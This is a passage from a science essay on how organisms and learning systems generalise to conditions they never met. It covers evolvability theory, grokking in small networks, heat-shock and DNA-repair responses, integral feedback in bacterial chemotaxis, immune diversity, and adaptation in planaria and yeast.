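In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants, each tested on a limited sample of conditions. If any variants beat the current rule by more than a set margin, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a variant with roughly the same score replaces it. Selection depends only on total scores, not on which cases a rule got wrong. Valiant calls a class of ideal functions evolvable if this process can reach a performance close to 1 from any starting rule, without the population or the number of generations having to grow exponentially with the number of conditions.

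He proved that rules such as "respond only if A, B and C are all present" are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally common. Suppose this is the ideal rule. An organism that begins by responding every time is wrong in 7/8 of cases. Making the response depend on A reduces the error rate to 3/8. Making it depend on an irrelevant condition D also reduces the error rate, to 1/2, because the organism responds less often. Selection may therefore favour D for a while. Once A, B and C are all in the rule, dropping D reduces the error rate, and the process ends with the ideal rule.

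By contrast, Valiant showed that parity rules, such as "respond if an odd number of A, B and C are present", are not evolvable in the same setting. A variant that uses A and B but ignores C does no better than chance, so there are no partial improvements for selection to favour. Yet parity rules are as short as the evolvable ones. With n conditions, n bits are enough to specify either kind of rule, one for each condition it may include. Selection can therefore fail to find a correct rule even when that rule is short.

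Valiant's guarantee, like the Occam bound, covers only the mix D. If the ideal response requires 20 conditions to be present together, and all combinations are equally common, the response is needed about once in a million cases. An organism that never responds has a performance of 0.999998, although it fails in every one of those cases. Valiant notes that a change in D can reduce the performance of any given rule. He leaves open whether any significant class of functions can evolve under every possible D. Even if one can, this would only ensure that selection could keep improving the rule after a change, but the organisms alive at the time would still have to survive the change.

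### How a cost on connections helped simulated organisms generalise

Selection can favour compact solutions directly if complexity reduces fitness. Kouvaris and colleagues tested the effect of such a penalty in simulations of embryonic development. Each simulated organism inherits the starting activity of its genes and a set of interactions, which determine how strongly each gene raises or lowers the activity of the others. Development applies these interactions repeatedly, turning the starting pattern of activity into an adult pattern.

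The target patterns represent eight insect-like bodies. Each body has four parts, such as antennae and forewings, and four traits describe each part. Each part has two useful forms, which the eight bodies combine in different ways. Selection used only three of the bodies as targets, one at a time, switching to the next every K generations. Fitness was the match between the adult and the current target, minus a penalty for the interactions in some runs. A mutation survived only if it raised fitness on the current target. Interactions mutated much more slowly than starting activities.

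The researchers then froze the evolved interactions, generated 5,000 random embryos and recorded which adults developed. Nearly every embryo would grow into one of the three past targets if the network had only stored those, but the other five would also appear if it had captured how the bodies are built.

| Conditions during evolution | Adults that developed from random embryos |
|---|---|
| New target every 2 generations | One compromise that matched none of the three targets |
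| New target every 40,000 generations | All three targets, and three new bodies less often |
| New target every 2 million generations | Only the first two targets |
| New target every 4 million generations | Only the first target |
| Every 20,000 generations, with random noise in the targets | Mostly past targets, with new bodies somewhat more common |
| Every 20,000 generations, with a cost that favours weak connections | Much the same as with noise |
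| Every 20,000 generations, with a cost that favours few connections | All eight bodies |

With very fast switching, each part of the compromise body took the form more common among the three targets. With very slow switching, development became so committed to the early targets that it could not learn the later ones. No switching interval alone produced all eight bodies.

When targets changed every 20,000 generations without noise or a penalty on connections, the networks at first got better at producing both past and new bodies, but later kept improving on past bodies while getting worse at new ones. This is *overfitting*, in which a system fits accidents of the tested cases instead of the pattern that also holds in new ones. Noise only delayed the overfitting. The penalty that favours weak connections kept performance on new bodies steady, while the penalty that favours few connections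 reduced the error on new bodies to zero.

Correlations between traits explain the difference. Traits within one body part vary together in every target, so their correlation is 1 or −1. Traits in two unrelated parts might match in one or two of three targets, so their correlation is only −1/3 or 1/3. A suitable cost on each connection removes the links that reflect these weaker correlations and keeps the strong ones, so the parts can combine freely. But if two unrelated parts had happened to match in all three targets, the tests could not have distinguished that accident from a real regularity.

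The strength of the penalty on connections also matters. In the model, a setting of 0.22 produced all eight bodies, while at 0.4 the network learned nothing. A preference for few connections suited this problem because the parts were independent. If hindwings were useful only together with forewings, a network without links between parts would keep producing useless bodies.

The evolved interactions improve the supply of useful variants, but an organism from these simulations still would not do well in a new environment straight away. In a final experiment, the researchers kept the interactions fixed and let the starting activities evolve towards each of the eight targets for up to 2,500 generations. Populations with a history of noise or connection costs adapted faster than those without such a history, but this advantage depends on further selection.

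### Double descent and the case for large networks

Frank argues that larger regulatory networks should generalise better, which seems to conflict with a preference for few connections. His argument starts from double descent, a pattern found in machine learning. As a model gains parameters (numbers that training can adjust), its error on new cases falls, rises to a peak and then falls again.

Fitting a curve to ten slightly inaccurate measurements shows how this can happen. A straight line has two parameters and may miss a real bend in the data. Exactly one polynomial with ten parameters passes through all ten points, and it may swing wildly between them. With 1,000 parameters, countless curves pass through all ten, and the training method determines which one results. Common methods tend to produce a smooth curve, which usually does better on new measurements. Error peaks near ten parameters,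 which is just enough to fit the data exactly. Error can also fall, rise and fall again as a single large model trains.

Frank draws on three explanations. Simple solutions occupy larger regions in the space of parameter settings, so learning is more likely to end up in one. Spare parameters also help a model separate the underlying pattern from noise. Finally, spare parameters spread errors over many small mismatches, whereas a model at the peak concentrates its errors in directions where past data hardly varied. A new environment that differs in one of those directions would greatly harm such a model.

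Frank treats genes' regulatory connections as parameters and predicts that yeast should generalise more than bacteria, and multicellular organisms such as animals more than single cells. He also expects older regulatory circuits to work across a wider range of conditions than recently evolved ones, because the recent circuits may still be in the brittle phase before error falls for the second time.

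Frank presents no new data, and these comparisons would be hard to interpret. Bacteria and yeast differ in more than the size of their regulatory networks, including in population size and the conditions their ancestors met. An old circuit has usually been exposed to more environments than a new one, so if it works in a wider range, that may be because selection has acted on it in more of them. A convincing experiment would have to vary network size while keeping the history of selection the same.

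The analogy with machine learning is also uncertain. Frank relies partly on the tendency of gradient-based training to find smooth solutions. Gradient methods calculate which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, whereas mutations are random. The argument that simple solutions fill more of the space of possible solutions could still apply, because random changes also reach large regions more easily than small ones.

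Frank's claim that biology tends not to penalise complexity strongly is harder to accept for bacteria, where selection may act even on the energy needed to copy unused DNA. If so, that energy demand may keep bacterial networks small, and his ordering would still hold for networks but would explain little about why generality evolved.

### Few parameters and simple behaviour are different things

Kouvaris and colleagues kept the number of genes fixed and varied the penalty on connections, so they did not test whether a larger network generalises worse. Frank expects large networks to succeed because they settle on simple solutions. The two arguments are compatible if generalisation depends on how simply a network behaves, since a network with many parameters can still behave simply.

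The Occam bound can take account of this. Every possible behaviour gets a weight before any tests, and the weights add up to at most 1. The same proof then bounds the error by (ln(1/weight) + ln(1/d))/m. A behaviour that random parameter settings produce once in 2¹⁰⁰ tries can count as a 100-bit rule, even in a network with a million parameters. Keinath-Esmail and Louis report that deep neural networks strongly favour functions with short descriptions. The networks learn simple functions of yes-or-no inputs well but do poorly on complex ones, which are the vast majority.

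Small neural networks that learn arithmetic show the difference. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained Transformers, the type of network that language models use, on modular division. This arithmetic uses the numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and counting starts again at 0 after p − 1. If p is 7, then 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which is 3 more than 7. Song and Ye trained the networks on a random half of all possible pairs and tested them on the other half.

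A network can get the training half right by memorising it, but it needs a general method to solve the rest. When p is 113, memorising the training half takes about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye measured how much random information their networks could store and found about 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorisation should require about 55,000 parameters. The smallest networks that solved both halves had slightly fewer, which means their solutions were more compact than a stored table.

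Somewhat larger networks could have memorised the training half but learned the general method without doing so first. Still larger networks memorised first and solved the test half only later, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Song and Ye attribute the difference to which happens faster, memorising or learning the general method. Memorising gets much faster as a network gains spare capacity, while learning the general method speeds up less with size. By their fitted formula, memorising takes about 3,100 passes through the data when the data would fill half of the network's capacity, and about 37 when it would fill a tenth. For p = 197 and p = 199, no network size they tried memorised first in all ten runs.

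Size therefore affected how networks reached the general method, but both large and small networks could reach it. The number of training examples can matter more than size. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found that 41% more data halved the time a network needed to generalise, while doubling the network's width made it generalise only about 1.2 times faster. The estimate for width comes from just three sizes.

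Other measurements suggest that networks become simpler internally when they generalise. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a network's weights vary. Effective rank fell by 10.5% in simple networks that found the general method and by 1.1% in networks that only memorised random answers. In Transformers, the drop came when a network began to generalise rather than when it finished memorising. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) also found simpler internal representations at this point. The timing is consistent with simplification causing generalisation, but some other change during training could cause both.

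These networks generalise within a narrow domain. The test pairs come from the same table as the training pairs, and when half the table is used for training, nearly every number appears in both sets. A network trained with p = 113 has no symbol for 113 or any larger number, so its success on the test half is no evidence that it could divide with a different prime.

### A compact rule can give a wrong answer where a table gives none

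Compactness makes a solution give answers outside the tests, but those answers can be wrong. In the doubling problem, the stored table has no answer at x = 4, while the rule 2x gives 8. Suppose the signal is the amount of food in sight, the response is how much to eat, and the animal's stomach holds only 6 units. The best answer at 4 is then 6. The rule "double the signal, up to a maximum of 6" gives that answer and is also correct at 1, 2 and 3. It is slightly longer than plain doubling, so if we preferred short rules, we would pick plain doubling and get the wrong answer at 4.

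A short solution can also fail in many cases at once, because it applies the same rule to all of them. If that rule is wrong beyond x = 3, it may be wrong for every larger signal, whereas separate mechanisms for separate cases can fail one at a time. Whether the rule works in new conditions depends on whether the process that made it work in the tests, such as food being useful to an animal with room for more, still operates there.

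## Adaptations that respond to a cause many hazards share

Hazards that seem unrelated often damage an organism in the same way. Heat and heavy metals both make proteins lose their shape, and drying and radiation both break DNA. A mechanism that detects or repairs such damage can therefore help against a hazard that the organism's ancestors never met.

Suppose a hazard h changes a variable x inside the cell, so that x = f(h), and the cell's response depends only on x. If a new hazard raises x to a value that familiar hazards often produced, the cell gives a response that selection has already tested.

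The mechanism can protect against a new hazard only if the hazard acts through x, the variable that the mechanism senses or repairs. Even then, the hazard may push x beyond the range that the mechanism can handle, or do further damage that x does not reflect. A hazard that does not affect x requires a defence that searches for a new response, such as immunity or learning.

### How misfolded proteins set off the heat-shock response

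A protein is a long chain that works only in the right folded shape. Heat makes some proteins misfold, which exposes water-repelling stretches that clump together. Cells react by making more chaperones, proteins that hold the exposed stretches and help the chain refold. Biologists call this the heat-shock response, but it doesn't require heat. *Interplay between HSF1 and p53 signaling pathways in cancer initiation and progression* lists heavy metals, acid, oxidative stress and salicylates (the family of drugs that includes aspirin) as other triggers. High concentrations of alcohol also trigger it.

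A protein called Hsf1 links damage to response, switching on chaperone genes by attaching to the DNA beside them. *Cytoplasmic protein misfolding titrates Hsp70 to activate nuclear Hsf1* (Masser, Kang and colleagues, 2019) reports that in unstressed baker's yeast cells, a chaperone called Hsp70 holds Hsf1 and keeps it off the DNA. Hsp70 grips Hsf1 with the same pocket it uses for misfolded proteins, so Hsf1 and misfolded proteins compete for that pocket.

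Proteins that misfold under stress bind Hsp70, leaving less of it to hold Hsf1. The freed Hsf1 binds DNA and switches on the genes for Hsp70 and other chaperones. As Hsp70 becomes plentiful again, it recaptures Hsf1 and the response ends. Biochemists call this titration, because the amount of misfolded protein determines how much Hsp70 remains free. In the yeast, half an hour at 37 °C left only 47% of one main form of Hsp70 in solution, while the rest joined the clumps. On this account, a metal that tied up as much Hsp70 as heat does would free as much Hsf1.

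Masser and colleagues also separated the effect of misfolding from that of heat. Three minutes at 43 °C reduced the contact between Hsp70 and Hsf1 by 77%. They then gave other cells, kept at 25 °C, a faulty building block that makes new proteins misfold. Contact fell too low to detect, and Hsf1 became active without the cells being heated.

In the opposite experiment, they stopped cells from making proteins just before heating the cells to 37 °C. Most of the proteins that clump in heated yeast are newly made, so few clumps formed. One gene that Hsf1 controls produced only about a quarter as much RNA as in other heated cells. Depriving cells of leucine, which they needed to make proteins, reduced that gene's RNA fivefold.

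A cell may detect a new kind of damage but be unable to repair it. Chaperones cannot remove a faulty amino acid from a protein, so the cell has to destroy the protein instead. The heat-shock response helps with this by increasing the machinery that breaks proteins down, but chaperones seem to provide much of the response's benefit. *More than the 'master regulator of cytosolic proteostasis'* reports that supplying just two chaperones restored growth, although slow, in unstressed yeast with impaired Hsf1.

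The response also depends on where the damage occurs. *Navigating the landscape of protein folding and proteostasis* explains that this response detects misfolding in the cytosol, the fluid that fills most of the cell, while separate responses deal with misfolding in other compartments. A poison that kills without making proteins misfold would not trigger any of these responses.

Extreme stress can change which genes respond and how strongly. Masser and colleagues heated mutant yeast that could not easily release misfolded proteins from Hsp70, and only 13% of the Hsp70 stayed in solution. The heat changed the activity of 860 genes that it does not significantly affect in normal yeast, and it raised the RNA from one chaperone gene 310-fold instead of 30-fold. Normal yeast switched on one gene from this "hyper-stress" programme at 45 °C, although they turn it down at 37 °C.

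Once misfolded proteins have occupied nearly all the Hsp70, further misfolding can release little more Hsf1. Extreme heat also causes changes in gene activity that mild heat does not. These experiments measured gene activity, so they do not show whether the additional changes help cells survive.

### Why a bacterium that survives drying also survives radiation

The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* survives far more radiation than its natural surroundings deliver. According to *Basal DNA repair machinery is subject to positive selection in ionizing-radiation-resistant bacteria*, killing 90% of its cells takes about 15,000 grays (the unit of absorbed radiation), compared with about 700 for *E. coli*. Background radiation on Earth is typically around a thousandth of a gray a year, so it would take some 15 million years to deliver 15,000 grays. Natural radiation is therefore unlikely to have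 selected for the bacterium's resistance.

Radiation breaks the DNA of *Deinococcus radiodurans* at the same rate as in *E. coli*, but *D. radiodurans* repairs the breaks more efficiently, according to *Genome-Wide Transcriptome and Antioxidant Analyses on Gamma-Irradiated Phases of Deinococcus radiodurans R1*. The most dangerous breaks cut both strands. In most species, enzymes then digest the DNA from the exposed ends, but *D. radiodurans* makes proteins that limit this loss, as *Preserving Genome Integrity* explains. Each cell also carries four to eight copies of its chromosomes, so an intact stretch of one copy can guide the repair of another.

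Drying can break DNA too. In 1996, Mattimore and Battista tested whether the bacterium needs the same abilities to survive both hazards. They took mutants of *D. radiodurans* that had lost their resistance to radiation, dried them for weeks and then added water. All the mutants survived much less well than the normal strain. The longer the bacteria stayed dry, the more DNA breaks they accumulated. Mattimore and Battista concluded that resistance to radiation is a by-product of adaptation to drying.

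The mutants show that surviving radiation and surviving drying depend on some of the same functions. They don't establish which hazard selection acted on, so the case for drying is based on how common it is and how rare large doses of radiation are.

Later measurements fit the link between resistance to drying and resistance to radiation. In *Isolation and characterization of multiple-stress tolerant bacteria from radon springs*, about 33% of *D. radiodurans* cells survived 14 days of drying and 31% survived 28 days, compared with 2.6% of *E. coli* after 14 days. Two radiation-resistant bacteria from the springs survived drying better than *D. radiodurans*. *Effects of Desiccation and Freezing on Microbial Ionizing Radiation Survivability* reports that the two kinds of resistance occur together across the tree of life.

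It is less clear which kind of damage matters most. Radiation causes only about 20% of its DNA damage directly. The rest comes from reactive oxygen molecules that radiation creates in the cell, which also harm proteins. *D. radiodurans* contains about 300 times as much manganese as radiation-sensitive bacteria, and manganese helps protect its proteins.

The bacterium can also spend eight days in a desiccator without obvious double-strand breaks in its DNA, so surviving a short dry spell cannot depend mainly on repairing them. Repair may matter more over weeks of drying, as breaks accumulate, while protected proteins may help throughout. If so, drying and radiation both damage DNA and proteins, and resisting them requires both DNA repair and protein protection.

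*Radiation-resistant bacteria in desiccated soil and their potentiality in applied sciences* gives sunlight a larger role, arguing that it produces reactive oxygen in dry soils and that bacteria there evolved resistance in response. On this account, a different pressure selected for the resistance, but the bacteria would still survive radiation doses not found in nature because radiation causes damage that natural conditions also cause.

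Bdelloid rotifers are microscopic animals that can also survive drying and radiation. *Back to the roots, desiccation and radiation resistances are ancestral characters* found that DNA breaks accumulated during drying in all three species tested. But among species that tolerate drying, resistance to radiation did not depend on how often their original habitat dried out. The rotifers may have inherited this resistance from a common ancestor and lost it only slowly where they seldom need it.

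How much radiation *D. radiodurans* can survive depends on the state of its cells. In liquid, a dose of 25,000 grays kills an entire culture of 10 million cells. If the cells are dried for five days and then frozen at −80 °C, it takes 140,000 grays to kill them all, probably because they contain little liquid water for radiation to turn into reactive molecules.

More extreme drying can also sharply reduce the bacterium's survival. *The responses of an anaerobic microorganism, Yersinia intermedia MASE-LG-1* cites an experiment in which three days in a space vacuum reduced its survival more than a thousandfold compared with drying alone. Seven days in a simulated Martian atmosphere reduced survival less than tenfold. The bacterium's tolerance of ordinary drying did not fully carry over to the vacuum, although a vacuum also dries cells.

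### How integral feedback cancels any steady background

*E. coli* swims in straight runs separated by brief tumbles that point it in a random new direction. The cell is too small to compare concentrations at its two ends, so it compares them over time and tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractant, such as a nutrient, is rising. This behaviour, called chemotaxis, takes the cell towards the source.

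For this to work, the tumbling rate has to return to its baseline once the concentration stops changing. Otherwise a high background would suppress tumbling altogether, and the cell could not react to a further increase. According to the Biocircuits textbook chapter *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, *E. coli* returns to its baseline over about a 100,000-fold range of background concentrations.

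A simple control system has the same property. Let u be the input, y the output and z a correction that builds up over time:

y = u − z

dz/dt = k(y − y₀)

Here y₀ is the baseline and k sets the speed of the correction. When y is above y₀, z grows and pulls y down, and when y is below y₀, z shrinks and y rises. In a steady state dz/dt = 0, so y must equal y₀, whatever the value of u. Engineers call this *integral feedback* because z adds up the past differences between the output and its baseline.

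Suppose y₀ is 5 and u rises from 7 to 107. The output y jumps from 5 to 105, and its distance from the baseline then shrinks as 100e⁻ᵏᵗ. Doubling k halves the time this takes but doesn't change where y ends up. This return to baseline depends on z keeping its value when y is at y₀. If z leaked away, so that dz/dt = k(y − y₀) − cz with k = 9c, the output would settle at (u + 9y₀)/10, and the same rise in u would leave y permanently 10 units higher.

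Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed how bacteria could achieve this. The output is the activity of the cell's receptors, which causes tumbling. Attractants make receptors less active, while small chemical tags called methyl groups make them more active, so the signs are the reverse of those in the example. An enzyme called CheR adds tags at a constant rate, and another called CheB removes them only from active receptors. In a simplified version, the number of tagged receptors m changes as

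dm/dt = V_R − V_B · A/(K + A)

where A is the number of active receptors, V_R is the rate at which CheR adds tags, V_B is the fastest rate at which CheB can remove them, and K is a constant. Setting dm/dt to zero gives

A = K · V_R/(V_B − V_R)

as long as V_R is less than V_B. The attractant concentration does not appear in this formula, so activity returns to the same level at any steady concentration. If CheB also removed tags from inactive receptors, the formula would include their number, which does depend on the attractant. An exact return would then require the enzyme levels to suit each particular pair of concentrations.

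Barkai and Leibler tested a fuller model by randomly doubling or halving every reaction rate and enzyme concentration. More than 80% of the altered versions still came within 15% of an exact return to baseline. *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2000) showed that the model contains integral feedback and argued that an exact return requires some form of it unless the parameters are finely tuned. *Complete characterization of robust perfect adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* (Hirono, Gupta and Khammash, 2023) identified, for a broad class of chemical networks, the integral feedback behind every exact return that does not depend on particular reaction rates.

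Uri Alon and colleagues tested the prediction in living *E. coli* in 1999. They changed the amounts of the network's proteins, added the attractant aspartate and measured tumbling on video. Precision is the steady tumbling rate without the attractant divided by the rate after adaptation to it, so a precision of 1 means that tumbling returned exactly to its original rate.

| Change to the cells | Tumbles per second without aspartate | Minutes to adapt | Precision |
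|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 10 | 0.98 ± 0.05 |
| CheB at 0.4 times the normal level | 0.66 | 7 | 0.98 ± 0.12 |
| CheB at 12 times the normal level | 0.14 | 15 | 1.09 ± 0.11 |
| No CheZ, a protein that helps switch off the tumbling signal | 1.6 | 10 | 1.10 ± 0.14 |
| Six of the network's proteins at about 5 times the normal level | 0.30 | 3 | 1.04 ± 0.07 |

Precision stayed close to 1 throughout, while the baseline tumbling rate varied more than tenfold and the time to adapt fivefold. When the researchers varied CheR from about 0.4 to 6 times its normal level, the time to adapt fell from 23 minutes to about one minute and the baseline tumbling rate roughly tripled, but precision again stayed close to 1. The formula for A predicts that the baseline will change, since A depends on the enzyme levels V_R and V_B.

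The chemotaxis system tolerates large changes in the amount of CheR but not its absence. Cells without CheR did not tumble or adapt. In *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network*, bacteria that evolved without CheR partly recovered their ability to spread by chemotaxis, but their receptors still did not adapt within minutes.

Barkai and Leibler pointed out that the network should adapt to any environmental change that affects receptor activity. Temperature is one example. *Mechanism of bidirectional thermotaxis in Escherichia coli* found that a sudden rise in temperature temporarily reduced the network's activity, much as an attractant does. The network also adapts to methylaspartate, a chemical relative of aspartate that attracts *E. coli* but gains the cell nothing, because it cannot use the chemical as food.

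An exact return to baseline is guaranteed only when the input is steady, as *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) explains. If u rises at a constant rate r in the simple control system, z must rise at the same rate to keep up, which requires y to stay r/k above its baseline. A swimming cell that keeps meeting more attractant can therefore operate away from its baseline as long as the rise continues. In the model from *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion* (Jiang, Ouyang and Tu, 2010), cells climb faster in steeper gradients only up to a critical steepness, which depends on how quickly they adapt.

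An exact return also depends on several assumptions about the chemistry. In *Perfect and near perfect adaptation in a model of bacterial chemotaxis*, Mello and Tu (2003) derived six conditions for an exact return in a more complete model, and questioned the assumption that CheR works at a constant rate. They also found that the return can be almost exact even when some of the conditions fail, which may explain why real cells adapt so well despite not matching the simple equations.

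The correction z can also reach a maximum, in which case the output stays above its baseline whenever u exceeds y₀ plus that maximum. Each receptor has only four or five sites for methyl groups. In *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014) found that adaptation becomes less precise as attractant concentrations rise, most likely because these sites fill up. In their simulations, a precision as low as about 60% hardly slowed cells climbing a gradient, though it spread them more widely around the peak. Below that, cells hardly tumbled and sensed gradients poorly.

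Precision fell most for the amino acids serine and cysteine, so the cells are less able to follow gradients of either one above about 0.1 millimolar. Both amino acids also slow the growth of *E. coli* at those concentrations. Neumann and colleagues suggest that selection may have favoured the imprecision because it keeps bacteria from gathering where these amino acids would harm them.

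## Adaptations that search for a new response

Some organisms have a process that produces many candidate responses within one lifetime and keeps those that work. Selection then needs to have tested only the process, not the particular hazard. If a fraction f of candidates would work against a new hazard and the organism tries n of them independently, the chance that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

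If one candidate in 100,000 works, 100 tries have about a 0.1% chance of finding one that does, while a million tries almost always find one. The organism must also be able to recognise a success and survive its failures.

### How the immune system prepares for unknown microbes

In humans and most other vertebrates, white blood cells called B cells and T cells carry out such a search. Each cell has many copies of one receptor, a protein that binds molecules of a matching shape. B cells can also release a form of their receptor into the blood as antibodies. The genome contains only segments of the genes for these receptors, and each developing cell joins segments at random to make its own complete gene.

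An antibody consists of heavy and light protein chains. To make a human heavy chain, a cell joins one of about 40 V segments, one of 23 D segments and one of 6 J segments, which allows about 5,500 combinations. Light chains allow about 320, so there are roughly 1.8 million possible pairs. The cell also adds and removes random DNA letters where the segments meet, which raises the number of possible antibodies to at least 10¹¹. The number of possible T-cell receptors may exceed 10¹⁵. Nobody has enough cells to carry them all, and estimates of how many different ones a person has range from about 10⁸ to 10¹⁰.

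Random joining also produces receptors that bind the body's own molecules. T cells mature in the thymus, an organ in the chest, where other cells display fragments of the body's proteins. A developing T cell usually dies if it binds one of these fragments strongly. B cells that bind the body's own molecules may replace part of their receptor, become inactive or die.

When one of the remaining cells meets a molecule that fits its receptor, it can multiply, but usually only if other cells have detected signs of infection or damage. Ten divisions take three to five days and turn one cell into about 1,000. Some B cells then mutate their antibody genes at a rate of about one letter in 1,000 per division, roughly a million times the normal rate. The variants that bind best multiply further, so the body repeats mutation and selection within a few weeks, with binding as the measure of fitness. Some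 of the successful cells survive for years, which lets the body respond faster to a second infection.

In the early twentieth century, the immunologist Karl Landsteiner showed how far this search extends. He attached synthetic chemicals to proteins and injected them into rabbits, which made antibodies that bound the chemicals. Some of these antibodies could distinguish molecules that differed only in where an acid group was attached to a ring of carbon atoms. Because the chemicals were synthetic, selection could not have produced a separate antibody for each one in advance.

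The small chemicals provoked antibodies only when attached to a larger molecule such as a protein, because a B cell usually needs help from a T cell, and most T cells recognise pieces of protein. Most of these antibodies did not benefit Landsteiner's rabbits, so the experiments are evidence that the immune system can recognise new molecules, but not that its response to them is useful.

In an allergy, the immune system attacks something harmless, such as pollen or peanut protein, and a severe reaction can kill. Penicillin can cause an allergy by attaching to the body's proteins, in much the same way that Landsteiner's chemicals provoked antibodies. In these cases the immune mechanism works as usual, but the molecule it responds to is not a threat.

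In autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body. The thymus removes T cells that react to the body's own proteins, but this depends on which proteins it displays. A gene called AIRE enables it to make many that otherwise occur only in other organs. In people without a working copy of AIRE, the immune system attacks several glands. Even with a normal thymus, an antibody against a microbe may also bind to the body's tissue. In rheumatic fever, the immune response to a throat infection damages the heart.

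### Searching during growth

Gerhart and Kirschner (2007), in *The Theory of Facilitated Variation*, group adaptive immunity with several other "exploratory processes", which generate a huge number of outputs, often at random, and keep the few that something else stabilises. Inside a cell, for example, microtubules, the stiff fibres that help give the cell its shape, grow outwards from a centre in random directions and soon shrink back unless their tips meet a stabilising protein near the cell's edge. The cell can therefore build fibres to any place where it puts stabilisers, without a separate growth plan for each.

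Nerves find muscles in a similar way. An embryo's spinal cord sends out more nerve fibres than the body needs. Fibres that reach a target such as a muscle receive a protein that keeps them alive, and the others shrink back. Cells that lack oxygen release a signal, and blood vessels grow towards them.

These processes can fit nerves and blood vessels to a body shape that selection has never tested. When mutations lengthened the finger bones of bats' ancestors, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels could adjust to the new bones without matching mutations. Gerhart and Kirschner argue that this makes large changes in anatomy more likely to be viable. These processes are wasteful, because most of the fibres that grow out never connect to anything.

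The signal for blood vessels also shows how such a search can go wrong. A lack of oxygen normally marks tissue that the body should supply with blood, including the extra tissue of pregnancy. But a growing tumour also lacks oxygen, so blood vessels grow into it and feed it.

### Flatworms that regrow barium-tolerant heads

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow any part of their bodies. In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria* (2019), Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues put them in barium chloride, which blocks the channels that carry potassium through cell membranes. The membrane voltage of the head cells collapsed, and the heads disintegrated. In fresh barium solution, the worms then grew new heads that tolerated the barium.

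*The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, a review of such cases, describes a built-in response to barium as unlikely because the worms' ancestors would not have encountered it often. According to the review, nobody yet understands how the cells find the right genes to adjust. If the cells do this by trial and error, different worms might arrive at different solutions. The 2019 experiment could not test this, because Emmons-Bell and colleagues pooled the RNA of 25 worms in each sample.

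In *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026) therefore measured gene activity in 12 individual worms from a clonal stock. Each worm had regrown its head while living alone in barium. Of about 39,700 genes, 132 differed in activity between these worms and undisturbed ones. Ten of the worms had similar patterns of gene activity. The other two may form a second group, but two worms are too few to be sure. Worms that had shared a dish with 29 others differed consistently from isolated ones in the activity of only two genes.

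Regrowing a head changes gene activity even without barium, which the 2019 study did not account for. Kapsetaki and colleagues added a comparison with worms that had regrown from tail pieces in plain water. Only 42 of the 132 genes had also changed in those worms, so most of the response was specific to barium.

The similarity between worms is evidence against there being many equally good solutions, but it does not rule out a search. Separate searches can reach the same answer, and worms that tried something else may have been among those that died. Measuring gene activity also destroys the worm, so the researchers could record each worm's final gene activity but not the changes that led to it.

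Alternatively, the worms may already have a general response to overactive nerve cells, much as yeast responds to misfolded proteins whatever made them misfold. Barium makes nerve cells overactive, and so do many other disturbances. When Emmons-Bell and colleagues blocked chloride and calcium channels, heads survived their first exposure to barium. Kapsetaki and colleagues found that adapted worms had reduced the activity of genes for moving calcium into cells and chloride across tissues. A cell that reduced these flows whenever it became overactive would not have to search for a new response. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether other chemicals that overexcite nerve cells produce the same changes in gene activity.

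### Yeast with a rewired essential gene

The physicist Erez Braun and his group gave yeast a problem it is even less likely to have evolved to handle. Yeast needs the gene HIS3 to make histidine, which it uses to build proteins. The researchers put HIS3 under the control of the system that digests the sugar galactose, which yeast turns off when it has glucose. They then moved the cells to a medium with glucose but no histidine, where the normal response to glucose shut down a gene the cells needed to survive.

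The populations shrank but recovered. Stolovicki and Braun (2011), in *Collective Dynamics of Gene Expression in Cell Populations*, report that cells adapted within about 10 generations and passed the ability on for hundreds more. To test whether recovery followed a fixed programme, the researchers pumped cells back and forth between two vessels to keep them mixed as a single population. They then separated the vessels and switched both to glucose. The twin populations grew similarly, but the activity of 18 essential genes followed different patterns in each. A single fixed programme would not be expected to produce different patterns, although some of the differences may have been unrelated to recovery.

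In *Induced Mutations in Yeast Cell Populations Adapting to an Unforeseen Challenge*, Moore, Wei and colleagues (2014) followed the descendants of single cells. About half of all rewired cells placed on a glucose plate eventually produced a colony. Each cell produced 400 to 3,000 descendants in two or three days, and then growth stopped. When the researchers spread these descendants out on plates, no mature colonies appeared for five days, and then an average of 19 appeared per family. Only about one in 20 to one in 160 descendants therefore formed a colony, compared with about half of the original cells.

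The delay suggests that the cells changed after they met the problem. Some changes were mutations. Of 192 adapted colonies, eight had a mutation in GAL80, a gene that helps turn off the galactose system. But in 11 of 28 adapted strains, the researchers found no mutation in the nuclear DNA, not counting duplicated chromosomes, which they found in five strains. Some cells therefore probably inherited a change in gene activity rather than in DNA sequence.

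Moore and colleagues go further and argue that the cells' response to the environment directed mutations to GAL80, because the gene makes up only about 0.01% of the genome but had mutated in 4% of the colonies. This claim is disputed. The comparison is not a fair test of random mutation, because only cells that recover form colonies, and the group's earlier work found that GAL80 mutants do better than other rewired cells in glucose. Colonies would therefore contain more of these mutants than random mutation alone produces. The researchers reply that the mutations must have arisen within the first few divisions of renewed growth, because each was present in a large share of its colony. But a mutant that arose later could reach the same share if it grew faster than its neighbours.

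A mathematical model also favours random changes. In *A Model of Epigenetic Inheritance Accounts for Unexpected Adaptation to Unforeseen Challenges*, Osmanović, Rabin and Soen (2025) gave each cell a heritable state χ, such as its pattern of gene activity, and a death rate of

aN + b(χ − χ₀)²

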